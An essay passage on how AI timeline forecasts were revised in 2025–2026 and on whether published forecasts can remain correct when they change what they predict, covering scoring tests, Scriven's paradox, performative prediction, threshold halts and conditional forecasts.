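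The November revision was large. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave even odds that AI able to replace all human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, everyone in the group thought it more likely than not to arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent. Lifland and colleagues reached these views using half a dozen methods, whose central dates run from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Several of the methods use data about the same company, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

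In August, the group's own tracking showed that how much AI was speeding up AI research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario. Three months later, the group judged the same measure to be five months ahead. Part of the change was probably real and part came from better information, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

Other forecasters made similar revisions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of fully automated AI research before 2028, because the unusually fast progress that had seemed possible that year had not happened. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) shows forecasts moving later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. It also points out that people who update correctly shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since anyone who expects to raise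 their odds next month should raise them today.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this principle into a test in 2021. Take someone's successive probabilities for one event, square each change and add the squares, including the final move to 0 or 1 when the answer is known. If the person updates correctly, the total will on average equal

p(1 − p)

where p is the first probability. Larger totals suggest that the person is reacting to noise, and smaller ones that they are reacting too little.

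Suppose a forecaster gives an event in 2027 a 40 percent chance, lowers it to 15 percent and then raises it to 60. The expected total of the squared changes is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The two revisions already add up to 0.0625 + 0.2025 = 0.265, and the final move will add 0.16 if the event happens or 0.36 if it doesn't. The total will be about twice the expected amount. But 0.24 is only an average, and evidence sometimes does favor one outcome and then the other, so researchers would need many forecasters and many events to separate noise from bad luck.

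In December 2025 the group revised its forecast largely to correct faults in its own earlier model. That is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also shows that the earlier dates had deserved less confidence. In November 2026 the group was responding to a measurement that was very unlikely under its new model. Neither revision looks like mere noise. A different criticism, from thezvi, is that many of the people who changed their minds in November were catching up on evidence they should have used months before. He also worries that some have now gone too far and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

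If he is right about the delay, forecasters reacted too little at first and then all at once. Someone who noticed this error in September could have predicted the direction of the November revisions.

### What would show who forecasts best

Forecasters now disagree so widely that the next few years should settle some of the disagreement. The panel's experts gave AGI about a 20 percent chance by 2039, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of something at least as demanding before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Different definitions can't explain the gap, because the event with the earlier date is no easier to achieve.

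Suppose one side gives such a system a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2028, the other gives it 3 percent, and an onlooker trusts them equally. The onlooker should become 94 percent confident in the first side if the system arrives by then, and 66 percent confident in the second if it doesn't. If it doesn't arrive, the first side would lose some credibility but could reasonably say it had never claimed to be sure.

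The tournament's next large batch of questions is due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and domain experts at 9 percent. Both groups expected a no, so that result would hardly distinguish them, but a yes would count heavily against the superforecasters. Other questions cover spending on computer research, employment in rich countries and the share of American output that comes from software. The Forecasting Research Institute will also check whether people who predict well over five to eight years have different long-term views from everyone else, which it couldn't determine from the first 38 questions.

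Some of the most important forecasts for 2027 may be hard to score even then. The AI Futures Project counts an AI as able to replace all of a company's researchers if the company would rather lose the researchers than the AI. No company has to make that choice, and only people inside it would know which it would choose. To score the forecast, the forecasters and a company would have to agree beforehand on a substitute test that outsiders could check, such as the results of a research project that AI carries out alone.

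*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the group's forecasts also assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. In November the same forecasters called for such a slowdown because of what they had predicted. If companies or governments act on that advice, nobody will be able to score the forecasts.

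## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

*AI 2027*'s forecast will probably not come true if its forecasters get the slowdown they want. Companies, investors and governments read AI forecasts, and their reactions affect how fast AI develops, whereas forecasting rain has no effect on the clouds. Laplace's demon can ignore such reactions if it is outside the world, where nobody can learn its prediction, but if it is inside, giving the prediction is itself a physical event that affects what happens next.

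### A device that does the opposite

Suppose a forecaster must predict at noon whether a lamp will be on or off a minute later, by pressing a button marked "on" or "off". The buttons are wired to make the lamp do the opposite of what the forecaster predicts. Either prediction will therefore be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

The lamp is deterministic. A neighbour who knows that the forecaster will press "on" can correctly predict that the lamp will be off. The forecaster may know this too, but pressing either button would still give a wrong prediction. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if someone forced Laplace's demon to reveal its prediction to such a device. Extra knowledge or computing power wouldn't help the demon. Wolpert's proof relied on a question about the forecaster's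 own answer. Here the question is about an ordinary event, whether the lamp will be on, that depends on the forecaster's answer.

The philosopher Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that even keeping a prediction secret does not always solve this problem. He imagined someone, here called the avoider, who cares more about defying a predictor than about which option to choose.

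1. The avoider has all the predictor's data and can finish any calculation before having to choose.
2. If the data imply that the avoider will choose a certain option, the avoider can work this out too.
3. The avoider then chooses something else.
4. So the data imply either a false prediction or none.

Scriven thought it would be simple to program a computer to behave like this. He concluded, against Laplace, that determinism doesn't make everything predictable, even in principle, although people may be able to explain the choice afterwards. He noted that even astronomers could face a version of the problem, since predicting a comet's return might lead someone to intercept and destroy it.

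*Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, by Lewis and Richardson (1966), objected that Scriven's argument needs both the predictor and the avoider to finish their calculations. Suppose that reproducing someone else's calculation always takes at least one step more than the calculation itself. A predictor with time for 1,000 steps can predict an avoider with time for 900, but not one with time for 1,100. For both to finish, each would need more steps than the other, which is impossible. So there may be some avoider who escapes any given predictor, but Scriven wanted to show that a single avoider could escape them all. Giving the avoider unlimited time doesn't help, because if the predictor also had unlimited time, neither would ever finish.

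This is a good reply about secret predictions, but it doesn't affect the lamp, which doesn't need to calculate anything. The paradox therefore proves that no forecaster inside a deterministic world can announce a correct prediction of every possible event. It doesn't prove that people have free will, since a lamp has none. It also doesn't show that announced predictions often fail, since few people or machines do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts.

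### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

Some reactions to a forecast help it come true. The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. He meant a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true, according to *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024). A self-defeating prophecy prevents what it predicts.

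Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends partly on whether people want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who copy what they expect others to do "trackers" and those who do the opposite "hermits". Bank customers are trackers during a panic, so a rumour that a sound bank will fail can ruin it. Drivers are hermits, so if a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, they may fill it.

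Such reactions make forecasters' track records hard to interpret. A correct prediction that a bank would fail may have caused the failure, and a warning that prevented a disaster will look wrong.

Scoring rules can also reward forecasters for misreporting when forecasts influence the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a simple model in which the true chance of an event moves part of the way towards the published forecast. Suppose the chance starts at 20 percent and moves halfway. A forecaster who publishes 20 percent is right and can expect a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. Publishing 0 percent lowers the true chance to 10 percent and the expected score to 0.10, even though the forecast is now wrong. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally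 that the usual guarantee that forecasters do best by stating what they believe fails when their forecasts influence the outcome.

### How a published forecast can still come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that authoritative economic forecasts would invalidate themselves, because people would act on them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, replied with proofs that a forecaster can sometimes allow for this reaction and publish a number that still comes true (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

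Suppose a dangerous technology has an 80 percent chance of arriving within five years if nobody expects it. Published forecasts make people cautious, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers the chance by half a point. If p is the published forecast, the resulting chance is

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

If a forecaster publishes a chance of 80 percent, the warning lowers the actual chance to 40 percent. Publishing 40 percent would also be wrong, because the milder warning leaves the chance at 60 percent. A published forecast p is correct when p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives about 53 percent.

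This example can be drawn on a square graph, with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The reaction is a straight line that starts at 80 on the left edge, above the diagonal, and ends at 30 on the right edge, below it, so it must cross the diagonal. Any other reaction that stays within the square and has no breaks must also meet the diagonal, however much it curves.

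More than one forecast may be capable of coming true. If customers keep their money in a bank when they expect it to survive and withdraw it when they expect it to fail, either forecast can be correct, and what happens may depend on which one the forecaster publishes.

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera points out that to find it, the forecaster must know the whole reaction, including how much people believe the forecast. If people in the example respond half as strongly as the forecaster assumed, the correct forecast is 64 percent, and publishing 53 percent leaves the chance at 67 percent. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that, in a model economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

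### Where a threshold leaves no correct forecast

The proof also fails if people's reaction jumps. Suppose the government halts work on the same technology whenever the published chance is above 50 percent, and otherwise does nothing. A halt cuts the chance from 80 percent to 10.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance, gradual caution | Resulting chance, halt above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
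| 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 55% | 80% |
| 53.3% | 53.3% | 10% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% | 10% |
| 100% | 30% | 10% |

Under the halt rule, every forecast up to 50 percent is too low and every higher one is too high. The line on the graph jumps over the diagonal without touching it, so even a forecaster who knows the rule and all the probabilities exactly has no correct number to publish. A jump doesn't always rule out a correct forecast. If a halt still left a 60 percent chance, publishing 60 percent would trigger the halt and be correct.

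Scriven made this objection to Simon's result, arguing that in a two-candidate election some voters may change sides as soon as a candidate's forecast share passes 50 percent, because the forecast then names a likely winner. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that other critics also thought the assumption of a continuous reaction rarely holds in society. A government can avoid the problem by tying its halt to a measurement of the technology instead of a published forecast.

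The forecaster could also choose between two numbers at random. In the halt example, publishing 50 percent about 58 percent of the time and 51 percent the rest of the time gives an average forecast of 50.4 percent, which is also how often the technology arrives. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters who can randomise and learn from repeated cases can always be accurate on average, however abruptly people react. But he shows that such forecasts can be useless. In the halt example, the technology arrives 80 percent of the time after a forecast of 50 percent and 10 percent of the time after a forecast of 51 percent. Being right on average is also little help when an event happens only once.

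### What forecasts of population and AI have changed

Von Foerster's group wanted their population forecast to fail, since they proposed halving the birth rate and imagined a "people-stat" that would hold the population at a chosen level, as a thermostat holds temperature. The global birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. MacEachern suggests that von Foerster may have been betting that people would avoid disaster if women were free to decide how many children to have, and that if so, he was right.

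That doesn't mean his paper caused the change. MacEachern documents that it received plenty of attention, including a series of comic strips and many responses. A pregnant woman in Nova Scotia wrote to ask von Foerster to help change the laws on birth control, and he promised to use what influence he had. None of this shows that the paper altered a law or prevented a birth. Birth rates also fell for other reasons, such as rising incomes, and many other people were warning about population at the time.

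The evidence for Moore's law is better. Gordon Moore, who first noticed the trend, later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues, who quote him, add that the industry's official roadmaps used the trend as a baseline, which helped companies and governments coordinate their plans. This is good evidence that the forecast influenced decisions, but it is harder to say how much more slowly chips would have improved without it, since companies would have competed to make better ones anyway.

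Sarma and colleagues think that AGI forecasts have similar effects. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may discourage investment. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. They also say that optimistic forecasts make regulation seem more urgent, and regulation could slow development. It is therefore uncertain whether optimistic forecasts speed up or slow down development overall.

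Fisher and Severini argue that believing transformative AI is inevitable puts companies and countries under pressure to build it first. If a company is sure that a rival will build it anyway, stopping seems only to give up the lead. Companies that reason like this are trackers, and their shared belief could help bring about what they predict. But this is an argument about incentives, and they don't show that any company sped up because of a forecast. A company might race for profit even if it thought AGI was far away.

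One documented example of a warning influencing policy comes from May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to such warnings. The statement evidently affected what he said, and perhaps when he said it. This doesn't show whether it changed how anyone developed AI.

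### Forecasts with an "if"

*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide system to forecast the singularity, recommends wording predictions as "if no action is taken, then ...". It warns that people who trust a bleak forecast may panic or give up, and so help make it come true. People may also stop trusting forecasters whose warnings keep preventing the events they predict.

In the halt example, a forecaster can give the technology an 80 percent chance of arriving if there is no halt and a 10 percent chance if there is one. Both statements remain correct whatever the government does after reading them. Someone who thinks a halt has a 40 percent chance can combine them into an overall chance of 52 percent (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10), but that figure mixes a forecast about technology with a forecast about politics.

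The condition in a conditional forecast has to be precise. "If there is no slowdown" could mean that no law forbids the work, or that spending keeps growing at its present rate. A forecast can affect the outcome without breaking its condition, for example by attracting investors, so the forecaster should also state the assumed level of spending.

People can also easily confuse what tends to happen after a halt with what the halt causes. Suppose that without a halt, the technology has an 80 percent chance of arriving if research is going fast and a 10 percent chance if it is going slowly. A halt would cut those chances to 20 percent and 2 percent. If governments call a halt whenever research is going fast and never when it is going slowly, the technology will arrive after 20 percent of halts but in only 10 percent of the other cases. Halts would then seem to make the technology more likely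 to arrive, although they cut the chance by at least three-quarters in either situation.

The same mistake is possible when judging the effect of forecasts. If investment in AI rises after forecasters bring their dates forward, a new model may have caused both changes. The clearest test would be an experiment in which researchers chose at random who saw a forecast. Besco (2016) ran such an experiment with election polls and found that Americans were less willing to support their own party's candidate if the candidate was far behind. Researchers could show an AI forecast to a random half of a group of investors or officials and compare what the two halves did over the following year.

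Such an experiment would have to record actual decisions, since people may say that a forecast has alarmed them and then change nothing. Even a clear effect on investors would not show that the forecast had changed when AGI arrived. Researchers would also need to know how much the extra money sped up the work, and whether someone else would have supplied it a few months later.
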